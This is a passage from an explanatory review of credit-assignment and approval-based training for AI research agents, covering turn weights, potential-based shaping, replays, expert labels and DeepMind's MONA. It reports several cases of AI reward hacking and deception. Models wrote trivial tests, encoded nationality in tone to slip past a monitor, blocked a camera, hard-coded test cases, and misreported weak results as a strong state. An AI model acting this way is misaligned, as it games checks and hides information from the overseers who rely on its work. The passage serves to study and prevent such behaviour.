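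Some of the differences look like better research decisions. In one LSTM task, the network at first failed to learn. Faraday's coding agent tried to get around this by setting up the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, nudged its network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a saved copy that showed it.

It is hard to tell how much the turn weights contributed. Falck and colleagues introduced them at step 491 of 659, at the same time as the extra judge runs, so about three quarters of the training used uniform credit. To test the weights separately, they continued training from a late checkpoint with and without them. The average reward kept rising with the weights. Without them, it collapsed after 50 steps, while the randomness of the model's output spiked and then collapsed as well.

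This is decent evidence that the weights can keep training stable, at least from that checkpoint. It is much weaker evidence that the judge found the decisions that mattered, because any weighting that gave routine turns less influence might have helped. A run with the same weights shuffled among the turns would show whether their placement matters. The weights also don't guarantee stability. When the researchers trained the same base model to do its own coding, using the settings of Faraday's final stage, which presumably included the weights, the run collapsed after about 300 steps.

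Falck and colleagues note that Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, tried a different formulation of turn weights from an LLM judge and got negative results. The agents in that work answered factual questions with at most four searches each, whereas Faraday's attempts averaged about 50 turns, based on the turns Falck and colleagues logged. Dividing credit can help more across 50 turns than across four, so either the number of turns or the different formulation may explain the different results.

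### Credit from a judge that knows the ending

Faraday's judge reads the whole project before it assigns credit, so its weights reflect hindsight. In the filtering project, it could take into account that the rule failed against the random filter. In Faraday's training, the judge gave more weight to the early and middle turns, and to turns that handed work to the coding agent. That fits the idea that the plan matters more than the finishing touches.

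But knowing the ending can also bias the weights. Imagine a habit that has no effect on success, such as printing the configuration file twice. Half of all projects succeed, with an advantage of +0.5, and half fail, with −0.5. Under uniform credit these pushes cancel and training leaves the habit alone. Now suppose the judge gives the habit a weight of 2 when the project succeeded, because it looks like diligence, and 0.5 when the project failed, because the cause seems to lie elsewhere. The average push is

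$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 \times -0.5) = +0.375$$

So the habit spreads even though it does nothing, and more projects won't correct it.

The judge also has the original figure, so it can identify which turns brought the agent closer to a known answer. In original research there is no such figure, and a judge would have to guess which turns led towards the correct answer.

Another limitation is that the weights are shares of credit, so they can make a turn's push larger or smaller but can't reverse it. If the careful agent ran the random filter and then misreported the result, its attempt would score below average. The best the judge could do is give the random filter a weight near zero, so training would not reinforce the good decision to run it.

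*TRACE* (2026) avoids this by giving turns credit that can be positive or negative. In one example, an agent searching the web had to find how many of three women shared a surname, and it answered 0 when the right answer was 2. The method gave the first of its eight turns +2.31 and the seventh −4.05, so the good start earned credit despite the wrong answer. In another case, an agent had already found the correct answer when it mistook its own earlier wording for a second candidate and dropped the right one. That turn got −4.83. Research needs this kind of credit because a failed project can contain an excellent experiment.

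### Paying for steps without changing the goal

Developers can also add rewards for the steps themselves, but this can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a finished, correct project earns 1.0, and a developer adds 0.1 per experiment to encourage thoroughness. An agent that already has its answer would receive 1.0 for writing it up, but 1.2 for spending the rest of its time on twelve pointless experiments and never finishing, so training will favour the pointless experiments.

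In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of step reward that avoids this problem, potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which scores any situation the project can be in. It might be the estimated chance of success from there. Each decision then earns its ordinary reward plus the change in potential:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(o_{t+1}) - \Phi(o_t)$$

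Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, which has to match the one used in the return, and the potential has to be zero once the project is over. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, show why this is safe. When the shaped rewards are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), what remains is

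$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(o_t)$$

The situation $o_t$ was already fixed when the agent chose, so the same amount is subtracted from every option and the best option stays the best.

The developer could put the experiment bonus in this form by setting the potential to 0.1 times the number of experiments so far. Each experiment would still earn 0.1 immediately, but the potential drops to zero at the end, so the last step would subtract all of these bonuses. The twelve pointless experiments would then earn 0 in total, and the write-up would earn 1.0.

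A more useful potential for the filtering project is the estimated chance that the final report will hold up. Suppose this is 50% at the start and after the baseline, 60% after the extra seeds, 90% after the random filter and 95% once the agent abandons the rule, and that the report does hold up. The five decisions earn 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to 0.5, the final score of 1 minus the starting potential. The careless agent earns 0 for the baseline and −0.5 for stopping after one run. The gap between the two agents is 1, the same as without shaping, but the random filter now gets the largest reward as soon as its result arrives.

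Shaping only helps if the training algorithm uses the return from each decision onwards. Plain GRPO scores whole attempts, so shaping subtracts the same starting potential from every attempt at a task, and GRPO cancels this when it subtracts the group average.

Step rewards don't have to take this form, and Wu and colleagues give the exact condition they must meet. Let $Q_{\text{out}}(o,a)$ be the best final score the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $o$, and let $Q_S(o,a)$ be the best total of step rewards it can expect from then on. Every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if, in every situation,

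$$\arg\max_a Q_S(o,a) \subseteq \arg\max_a Q_{\text{out}}(o,a)$$

Any choice that earns the most total step reward must also be a best choice for the outcome. The sizes of the rewards matter only because they determine which choice earns the most. If the agent has to choose between a write-up worth 1.0 and pointless experiments worth 0.1 each, the bonus for experiments does no harm while there is time for only nine of them, because they earn at most 0.9. With ten there is a tie, so an agent that is optimal for the step rewards may pick either. With eleven, the experiments earn more than the write-up.

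Nobody can check this condition directly in open-ended research, because that would require knowing the best achievable final score from every situation. Wu and colleagues also prove a version that tolerates errors. If every wrong choice lowers the final score by at least some margin, step values that are off by less than half that margin can't change the decision. This suggests that step rewards are safest where a wrong choice would badly hurt the final score, and riskiest for close calls, such as whether to run a fifth seed.

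They then tested the theory on a task small enough for a computer to work out the best strategy exactly. An agent has to identify a hidden target, and before answering it can call tools that return noisy evidence, with a penalty for each call. Small models trained on the outcome alone behaved most like the best strategy. Models rewarded for the immediate progress of each call behaved most like a rule that picks whichever tool helps most right now. Adding a shaped reward to the outcome reward left the models close to the best strategy, as the theory predicts.

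The researchers also varied the weight given to later progress when rewarding the current action, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). In test situations where the two strategies lead to different actions, the models switched from the short-sighted rule to the best strategy at a weight between 0.5 and 0.7. The step rewards stopped violating the condition at a weight between 0.90 and 0.95. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model given written descriptions of the tools showed the same contrast between outcome and immediate rewards.

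Rewarding immediate progress could discourage research agents from taking steps that are useful only later. Reproducing the baseline at the start of the filtering project uses compute and gives the agent no new information, so such a reward would discourage it. Yet without the baseline, nobody could interpret the 1.4-point gain. However, Wu and colleagues used a small task with a hand-written scoring rule, and they say their results don't show what happens when a learned model gives the step rewards and makes errors.

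### Estimating what a decision was worth

A potential is only useful if it tracks how well the project is going. To estimate this, Xie and colleagues used a copy of the model they were training. After each search, they calculated the probability that the copy would now produce the correct answer, and rewarded the turn with the change in the logarithm of that probability. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered an average of 41.7% of questions correctly across seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 37.3% when trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, using only the final result. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gain over the best outcome-only method was smaller, 33.6% against 30.9%.

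The same experiments also tested a cruder step reward for correct tool use, which is closer to the 0.1 bonus. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored only 29.5%, well below training on the outcome alone, so badly chosen step rewards can be worse than none.

*IG-Search* (2026) likewise rewards each search by the information it adds, and feeds that reward into the advantages of the tokens that wrote the query. This helps when every attempt in a group fails, because their scores are then equal, so every advantage under plain GRPO is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Weights like Faraday's couldn't help in that case, since they would only multiply zeros, although Faraday's graded scores make exact ties unlikely. IG-Search beat the best comparable whole-attempt method by 1.6 points and took about 6.4% more training time. But both of these methods need the correct answer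 in advance, which a research project doesn't have.

Another option is a critic, a model that learns from past attempts to predict the final score from the current situation. *VETTA* (2026) trains one critic to estimate the value of both whole turns and the individual tokens within them, so that the update can credit a decision and the words that expressed it. Its 7-billion-parameter agent completed 95.5% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, but only 52.2% in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, also describes critics that use information the agent doesn't have. A critic still needs many finished projects to learn from, so in research it faces the same shortage of them as outcome training does.

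The most direct method is to replay the project. The developer saves the state of the project at some point, lets the agent finish it from there $m$ times, and averages the final scores to get an estimate $\hat V(o_t)$. Doing this again from the point just after the decision gives the value of the decision:

$$\hat A_t = \hat V(o_{t+1}) - \hat V(o_t)$$

This is the shaped reward again, with the replay average as the potential. Like outcome training, replaying only needs a score for the final result, but it doesn't mix the luck of earlier steps into a decision's credit.

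The problem is that replaying attempts from intermediate points takes a lot of compute. Each of Faraday's updates used ten tasks with eight attempts each, and by the end of training an attempt could take an hour, which comes to 80 hours per update on a slice of a GPU. Suppose a developer replays each hour-long attempt eight times from each of five points, at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes. One replay from each point takes 150 minutes in total, so eight from each take 20 hours, and an update needs 1,680 hours instead of 80.

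Even then the estimates would be poor. If about half the replays succeed, the average of eight is typically off by 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such averages by 25. Detecting a five-point gain would take about 1,560 replays on each side, the same number needed when comparing whole projects. Replays are shorter than whole projects, but each decision needs a new set of them.

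Longer projects make this worse. For the six-day projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, eight replays from each of five evenly spaced points would take 120 days of machine time per attempt. Even with unlimited machines, the replays from the first point would take five days. Saving the state is also hard when jobs are running in the background or the agent is using the internet, and it may be impossible in a physical laboratory.

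Replays also measure what a decision is worth to the current agent. If the agent can't yet follow up on the question of why removing data helps, replays from that point will mostly fail and the question will look worthless, even though a better agent might get a paper out of it.

Replacing the real experiments in the replays with predicted scores, like those Yang and colleagues used, would save resources, but any consistent bias in the predictions would also bias the credit. An experienced researcher can make a similar estimate without replays by judging how much a step is likely to help before anyone runs it. Approval rewards are based on this judgement.

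## Expert feedback on single research decisions

An experienced researcher can tell at step 2 of the filtering project that four more seeds are a better use of the budget than a larger model. To turn that opinion into an approval reward, a developer has to decide what the researcher sees, when the researcher judges, what scale to use and how the resulting label changes the model.

### From a label to an update

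In the basic loop Byrnes describes, the developer freezes the project at a small fraction of the agent's proposals, and an expert judges each of these before anyone carries it out. The update then applies only to what the agent did since its previous proposal.

If the freeze comes at step 3 of the filtering project, the expert should see what the agent could see: the question, the baseline, the five filtered runs, the remaining budget, and the proposal with its stated reason. The expert shouldn't see that the random filter later gained 1.2 points, because a known result is hard to ignore. A developer who also wants a hindsight judgement can ask for one after the expert has committed to a grade, then compare the two to find out whose foresight is good.

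The simplest label is a yes or a no, but it can't separate a reasonable experiment from an excellent one. Grades from 0 to 1 can, although one expert's 0.6 may be another's 0.8. Comparisons avoid that problem because the expert only has to pick the better of two proposals for the same situation, but both proposals may be bad. The order of presentation can also sway the choice, so it's worth showing each pair in both orders, as Trehan and Chopra did with their models.

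A developer can use the labels directly as rewards. Suppose the agent produces four proposals at step 3, and the expert grades a random filter 1.0, a second benchmark 0.5, a larger model 0.2 and an immediate write-up 0.1. The average is 0.45, so the random filter has an advantage of +0.55 and the write-up has −0.35. With $m$ proposals $a_k$ and grades $y_k$, the update is GRPO with one decision in place of a whole project:

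$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (y_k - \bar y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid o_t)$$

Nobody has to run any of the four experiments to calculate this, and nothing that happens later in the project changes it.

Training needs a lot of grades, however. The set-up that Lin and colleagues costed involved 25,600 proposals, and few developers could get experts to read that many (a later section covers prices). The usual answer is a process reward model, which learns from a smaller set of labels and then grades the rest. With comparisons, the model gives each proposal a score $R_\phi(o,a)$ and predicts the expert's choice from the difference:

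$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,R_\phi(o,b) - R_\phi(o,a)}}$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ so that these probabilities fit the experts' choices. A proposal that scores one point above another should win about 73% of comparisons. The next section describes one such model, DataPRM.

The reward model will have mistakes, and an agent trained against it will drift towards them. Lin and colleagues saw this when their predictor of experimental results ended up worse than chance without regular real runs. The equivalent of those runs here is to keep sending experts the proposals the reward model rates highest. A commenter on the blog post *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, sketches a pipeline of this kind for the steps in a model's reasoning. A person compares two possible next steps while AI debaters point out flaws in each. The person marks down any leap they can't follow, even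 a correct one. A judge model learns to imitate the person, a reward model learns from the judge, and the person keeps labelling as the agent improves.

### What a label tests

The question "Is this a good idea?" is too broad for expert feedback, because two experts may answer it for different reasons. A rubric can use narrower questions that depend on the kind of decision.

For the next experiment, the label should test whether it separates the live explanations at a fair cost. After the extra seeds, luck is no longer a plausible explanation of the 1.4-point gain. Two explanations remain: the rule finds harmful documents, or the model does better with less data whichever documents go. An expert can write down what each explanation predicts before anyone runs anything (the costs are invented):

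| Proposal | If the rule finds harmful documents | If any removal helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filter | Gain near 0 | Gain near 1.4 | 1 run |
| Second benchmark | Gain | Gain | 1 run |
| Larger model | Gain | Gain | 10 runs |

Only the random filter gives different answers in the two columns, so it gets the top grade. The larger model costs ten times as much and wouldn't help the agent tell the two explanations apart. But the grade is only as good as the expert's list of explanations. An expert who hadn't thought of the second explanation would consider the random filter a wasted run.

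For abandoning a line of work, the label should test whether the agent set a stopping condition, and whether it then met or ignored it. Before running the random filter, the careful agent might have written that it would drop the rule if random deletion produced more than half of the gain. Random deletion produced 1.2 of 1.4 points, or 86%, so dropping the rule deserves full marks. Other cases do worse:

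| What the agent did | Label |
|---|---|
| Set a condition, met it and stopped | Full marks |
| Set a condition, met it and carried on | Zero, unless it gives a reason that wasn't available before |
| Set a condition and stopped without meeting it | Low, for the same reason |
| Set no condition | Half marks at most, whether it stops or not |

The decision to carry on needs a label as much as the decision to stop does. The expert can look at the random filter's result because the agent had that result when it decided. The label is still a foresight judgement because the expert doesn't see what happened after the decision.

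A sanity check should be able to fail, and its failure should change the conclusion. Rerunning the evaluation on the same saved model gives the same number every time, so it can't fail unless something is badly broken. Trying the rule on a second benchmark could fail, but that wouldn't change the conclusion if the agent plans to report the first benchmark regardless. The random filter check meets both criteria, and would have met them even if the random filter had produced no gain. Reproducing the baseline at step 1 also meets both, though a reward for immediate progress would discourage it.

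### Which decisions go wrong

Experts can't label every research decision, so it helps to know where agents make bad choices. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five prominent machine-learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines. The main agent, based on GPT-5, had 12 hours and $10 of model usage per run. It beat the best baseline in one of 15 runs. That run also finished about 7% above the paper's own method, so the agent was capable of good work but rarely produced it.

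The researchers read the logs of more than 35 runs and listed seven recurring failures. The last column matches each failure to a decision an expert could label.

| Failure | What the agents did | Where a label would help |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in weak hypotheses | Committed to a method without basic checks such as reproducing the baseline | Sanity check |
| Impatience | Kept patching the first approach that ran | Abandoning a line |
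| Short-sighted tuning | Adjusted settings when the results called for a bigger change | Next experiment |
| Non-comparable experiments | Changed several things at once, or changed the evaluation | Next experiment |
| Poor use of time | Started expensive runs before checking the code, and left too little time for grading | Next experiment |
| Losing track of parallel experiments | Forgot what they had tried and what had failed | Abandoning a line, in part |
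| Context limits | Lost important information as the run grew longer | None |

On a reinforcement-learning task, one agent said its pipeline was in a strong state when its average score was about 17, while the baseline scored 3,395. An expert reading the proposal at that point would have asked for a comparison with the baseline. Another agent started three training jobs in parallel, saw empty logs, cancelled all three after 52 minutes and finished with a score of zero. It had set no stopping condition, and an empty log isn't much evidence that a job has failed.

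Catching some of these failures doesn't require an expert. A third agent watched a log file that had stopped growing at 12:57. It checked the file at least six times that evening, noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed, and decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer, but the job had crashed. A short script that compares file sizes would have caught this.

Better ideas wouldn't have been enough either. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told agents the core idea of the missing method, the runs that worked still fell short of the baselines. Giving the best runs another 12 hours and $10 didn't help. The researchers conclude that carrying out an idea is harder for agents than coming up with one, so labels on the choice of direction would have helped less here than labels on how the agents spent their hours. These agents used models from 2025, but the Opus 4.8 agents in *Can AI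 agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also settled on their first promising result too early.

### Hacks that take more than one step

An agent that is rewarded for honouring its stopping conditions can exploit the rubric for abandoning a line of research by writing conditions that are easy to honour, such as dropping the rule only if it worsens the benchmark score by ten points.

The expert also grades the condition when the agent writes it, but this may not stop the agent from writing soft conditions. Suppose a strict condition earns 0.9 and a soft one earns 0.7 because the expert finds it a bit lax. Later the agent honours the soft condition every time, earning 1.0, but honours the strict one only half the time, earning 0.5 on average. The strict condition then earns 1.4 in total and the soft one 1.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards across a project, so it teaches the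 agent to write soft conditions.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of behaviour a multi-step reward hack. In a single-step reward hack, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. In a multi-step hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return and none is sufficient alone. Multi-step hacks are often harder to catch because there are more possible sequences than single actions, early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead into situations that no reviewer has seen before.

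The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, comes from Google DeepMind. It removes the reward for the earlier step in such a plan, and reviewers don't have to spot the plan for this to work. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy picks the action with the best sum of present and expected future rewards:

$$\pi(o_t) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(o_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(o_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

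A myopic agent drops everything after the first term, which is the same as setting the discount $\gamma$ to zero:

$$\pi(o_t) = \arg\max_a \; r(o_t,a)$$

On its own, this would make an agent that never bothers with a baseline. MONA therefore splits the reward into an immediate part $r^I$, which comes from the environment, and an approval part $r^A$, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the project's prospects:

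$$\pi(o_t) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(o_t,a) + r^A(o_t,a) \big)$$

In most research steps $r^I$ is zero because nothing has finished yet, so all of the foresight comes from $r^A$. In the example, the strict condition now scores higher, 0.9 to 0.7, because later marks no longer count toward the step in which the agent wrote it.

MONA's approval resembles potential-based shaping, but shaping leaves the best policy for the final outcome unchanged, while MONA replaces later rewards with the overseer's forecast of each action's long-run value. If that forecast were correct for every action, the two methods would give the same result.

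Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result about incentives, using diagrams of which quantities influence which others. They say an agent has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control the present situation and reward and all later ones, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent may therefore still try to win over the expert who is grading it now, but training gives it no reason to set things up so that it can fool an expert later.

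### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments built to make reward hacking likely. They gave both methods the same rewards and changed only whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model turned a programming problem into ten test cases and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The code's score depended on the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers prompted the model to program badly because it otherwise had little left to learn. Across ten random seeds, the model given ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all have the same answer, and then code that worked only for them. Its measured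 reward was higher than the MONA-trained model's, but its code did worse on good tests that the researchers held back.

Part of MONA's success here probably came from the grader. In an interview on the AI-safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), MONA researcher David Lindner said the grading model seemed to favour thorough tests although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried a grader without that bias. If trivial and thorough tests had scored the same, MONA would only have removed the pressure towards trivial ones. Filan, the podcast's host, doubted that this would be enough, as trivial tests are also the easiest to write. MONA needs graders that at least slightly prefer the good option, and a rubric is one way to ensure that.

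The second environment involved loans. The model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. Over five seeds, the model given ordinary training learned to make nearly perfect decisions while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone, describing the same teacher, with the same income and expenses, more doubtfully when she was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The performance of the model trained with MONA didn't change and stayed close to 70%, the best possible without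 using nationality.

The third is a toy grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, so the hack is to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to do this, while fully myopic agents with good approval pushed in one box as intended.

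The researchers also used this environment to test an overseer with poor foresight. They calculated approval from a policy that behaves well and then added random noise. With more noise, the myopic agent failed the task more often and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent could do the job without blocking the camera at some horizon. This is encouraging for supervision by fallible experts, but the noise was random and the grid is tiny.

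### Why the expert mustn't see how it turns out

Approval stops working if it depends on the action's actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by replacing the grader in the loan task. After each rewritten application, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the rewrite. The training was still myopic, but the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites because the frozen model picked it up and made better decisions.

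That frozen copy is close to the replay method in the previous section. Replays, critics trained on final scores, and judges given the final result all reintroduce outcomes into the feedback. They may be good ways to divide credit for a reliable result among individual decisions, but a developer who adopts MONA because the results are unreliable can't use them.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. In research they would look something like this:

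| Source of approval | What it would mean for a proposed experiment | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert imagines finishing the project | Would this help me if I took over now? | Rejects anything the expert couldn't carry through |
| Expert predicts the step's value if the agent carries on | Does this look useful for the agent's project? | The expert's forecast may be wrong |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | What do they expect it to be worth? | They may foresee a high score without saying that it comes from a trick |
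| Expert actually finishes the project, for real or in a simulation | What result did the expert get? | The agent can nudge the expert into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes it in a simulation | What result did the simulation give? | Rewards any hack that works in the simulation |
| The agent finishes it for real | What was the final score? | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second row to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. People can usually judge a plan more easily than they can come up with one, so the first row gives up too much.

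An expert who sees no results still imagines them, and those expected results can influence the feedback. Filan worries about an overseer who can foresee that a plan will score well but not that it will do so for a bad reason. His example is an agent that sets up another optimiser and gives it a goal. In research, an agent might propose an automated search over filtering rules that keeps the one with the highest benchmark score. An expert may approve the search because they can confidently predict that the score will rise, but the search might raise it by finding a rule that favours documents resembling the benchmark. Lindner agreed that such approvals bring the outcome reward forward, and said the team had no general answer. The search would get a low grade under the rubric for the next experiment because it doesn't distinguish between explanations.

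### Hacks that fit in one step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding environment, the model sometimes wrote a solution that listed every test case and returned the expected answer for each. The length penalty, which is not part of MONA, removed the incentive to do this. Single-step hacks are the kind developers see most today. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems, reports in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that current models routinely hard-code test cases, train on the test set and play down problems, each of which can happen within one step of a research project.

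Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single step gives the agent less room to cheat and limits the damage, provided that developers make steps small enough to judge. They advise using the largest step that reviewers can evaluate accurately. Such steps are hard to arrange in research, where a single work order like those in Samanta and colleagues' system may take hours to carry out. An expert's approval of "run a random filter" covers only the decision and doesn't show whether the coding agent deleted the right number of documents, so the execution needs a separate check.

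The agent's explanation of its proposal is also part of the step. Byrnes expects this kind of training to make explanations gradually more elaborate, and to turn them into manipulation or false claims wherever the auditor can't check them. He thinks this is much better than training an agent to manipulate people into helping it escape, but it would still make the labels unreliable. The agent may also miss good strategies that people didn't foresee, as the section on current methods discusses. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They advise more monitoring for now, and see MONA as preparation for systems whose hacks people can't detect.

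### Plans and actions, not private reasoning

Many models reason at length before they act, and an expert could also give feedback on process by grading that reasoning. But a model rewarded for its reasoning will learn to write what graders like, which makes that reasoning less useful to developers who read it to find out what an agent is doing.

In the loan experiment, a monitor read everything the model wrote, found almost nothing to penalise, and missed that nationality decided every case. The experiment doesn't show that the monitor caused the concealment, because in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it favoured mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it in the tone. They suspect that the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality from the start. The later reward for the loan decision created the pressure to pass the information on.

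Farquhar and colleagues conclude from this that developers who train a system on a monitor's verdicts shouldn't use full-horizon reinforcement learning unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

A stated plan is better to grade than private reasoning, because the agent writes it for a reader and others can compare it with the record. If the agent says it will run a random filter and states when it would drop the rule, anyone can check later whether it ran the filter and what it did next. The private reasoning can then stay out of training and be used to spot problems that the labels missed.

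### Can an outsider judge a step?

Byrnes agrees that step-level approval achieves its aim of stopping training from rewarding small acts of power-seeking that nobody notices. But he doubts whether an agent trained this way could get anything significant done, because it would care only about how its next proposal would look in an audit, not about the project.

The auditor hasn't been working on the project. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature it uses to temper its steel. The auditor can't tell whether this question is useful or pointless without knowing the design in detail. The audit has to pick out a good proposal from a thousand or a million that look just as sensible, not just confirm it once it's made, because the audit is the agent's only reason to choose it. Byrnes suspects that proper audits would take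 about as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

Steps that gather information are even harder to judge. An agent might say that it is unsure about a laser-safety rule and ask to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't see whether the agent really is unsure and can only ask whether they would be unsure themselves. This objection matters more for research than for booking a restaurant, because most of research consists of gathering information.

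The MONA team's main reply is that judging ideas is easier than inventing them. Lindner told Filan that he often sees great ideas in research proposals that he would never have come up with himself. An agent trained on his approval could therefore become a much better researcher than he is, and one trained on better researchers' approval could go further. In a reply to a sceptic under the blog post, a team member adds that the overseer sees the project's history, so an occasional bad approval makes the agent inefficient but not useless. The team would also let the overseer see the immediate effect of an action, such as the page that a click opens. In both language-model experiments, the agents' true performance rose during MONA training, even though the graders in the loan task were no more capable than Gemini 1.5 Flash and those in the coding task had little knowledge of test coverage.

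Those tasks had two steps and fitted on a page, so they don't test Byrnes's point about context. The runs that Garikaparthi and colleagues studied came to more than a billion tokens in total. No expert will read that much, so experts will rely on a summary. If the agent writes the summary, it can leave out an awkward result. A researcher who follows one project from the beginning would be in a better position than an auditor who checks a random step. Byrnes's second objection has a better answer, which is that an expert can judge the four extra seeds without knowing what the agent privately believes, because one run can't rule out luck. Under the rubrics, the expert judges what the record has established, and that works as long as the record is complete and the expert can follow it.

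Byrnes limits his claim to future systems that learn more like a brain does, and says the penalty might be zero or even negative for present ones. He also thinks an agent could develop long-term aims of its own during training, whatever the rewards are. The MONA team concede they offer no guarantee against this.

### How much a label is worth

Labels can settle a decision with far less data than results can. Take a recurring decision, such as whether to run a random control before claiming that a selection rule works. Suppose that each expert picks the better option 70% of the time, independently of the others. Worthless labels would split evenly. With the same error standards as in the earlier calculation for finished projects, the number of labels needed is

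$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}\big)^2}{(0.7 - 0.5)^2} \approx 47$$

That calculation gave 3,120 projects for a check that raises the chance of success by five percentage points. Forty-seven is also the number of decisions with known answers that a developer would need to confirm that one expert does better than chance.

However, the projects show that the check works, while the labels show that experts favour it. This difference hardly matters if the experts' errors are independent, because the majority of 47 experts who are each wrong 30% of the time is wrong only about once in 500 decisions. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is also wrong 30% of the time. If every expert is wrong about the same 10% of decisions and errs independently on the rest, no number of labels brings the error rate below 10%, and a process reward model trained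 on those labels will repeat the shared mistakes in every project it grades.

Experts who learned from the same papers are likely to make the same mistakes. If nobody in a field suspects that a model might do better with less data, every expert will mark down a run that filters data at random as wasted, and their agreement will make the rating look reliable. Asking more experts from the same field can't reveal the mistake. A developer could find such mistakes by spending a small part of the budget on checks that the experts consider pointless and counting how often those checks overturn a result.

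## Experiments that compare feedback on steps with feedback on results

Researchers have compared the two kinds of feedback mostly on mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answer and a person can check each line of the working. The comparisons on data analysis and on agents are newer and narrower. How far any of their findings apply to research depends largely on how strongly the quality of the steps correlates with the quality of the results, and that correlation is unusually strong in mathematics.

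### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to solve grade-school word problems. In the process version, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. In the outcome version, they showed it five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on the ones that ended in the right answer, and repeated this several times. The outcome version needs a label of one to four tokens per problem, instead of a written solution of hundreds of tokens.

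For each of the 1,319 test problems, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave its most common answer. The outcome-trained model was wrong on 23.5% of problems and the imitator on 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human raters then checked the steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each model. At least one step was wrong in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions with correct answers and in 11.4% of the imitator's. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day, but still reached the correct answer, 12.

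The reasoning error rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The imitation-trained model had a lower rate than the outcome-trained model whether both raters had to object to a step (4.8% versus 7.9%) or one objection was enough (18.0% versus 31.7%).

Uesato and colleagues also trained two graders. The outcome reward model predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer. The process reward model learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. The researchers used the graders to choose among the 96 solutions and, in some runs, to train the solver.

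| How the solver was trained | How it chose an answer | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own correct solutions | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On people's solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On its own correct solutions | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On people's solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On people's solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
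| Against the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| On people's solutions, then against the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| On people's solutions, then against the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

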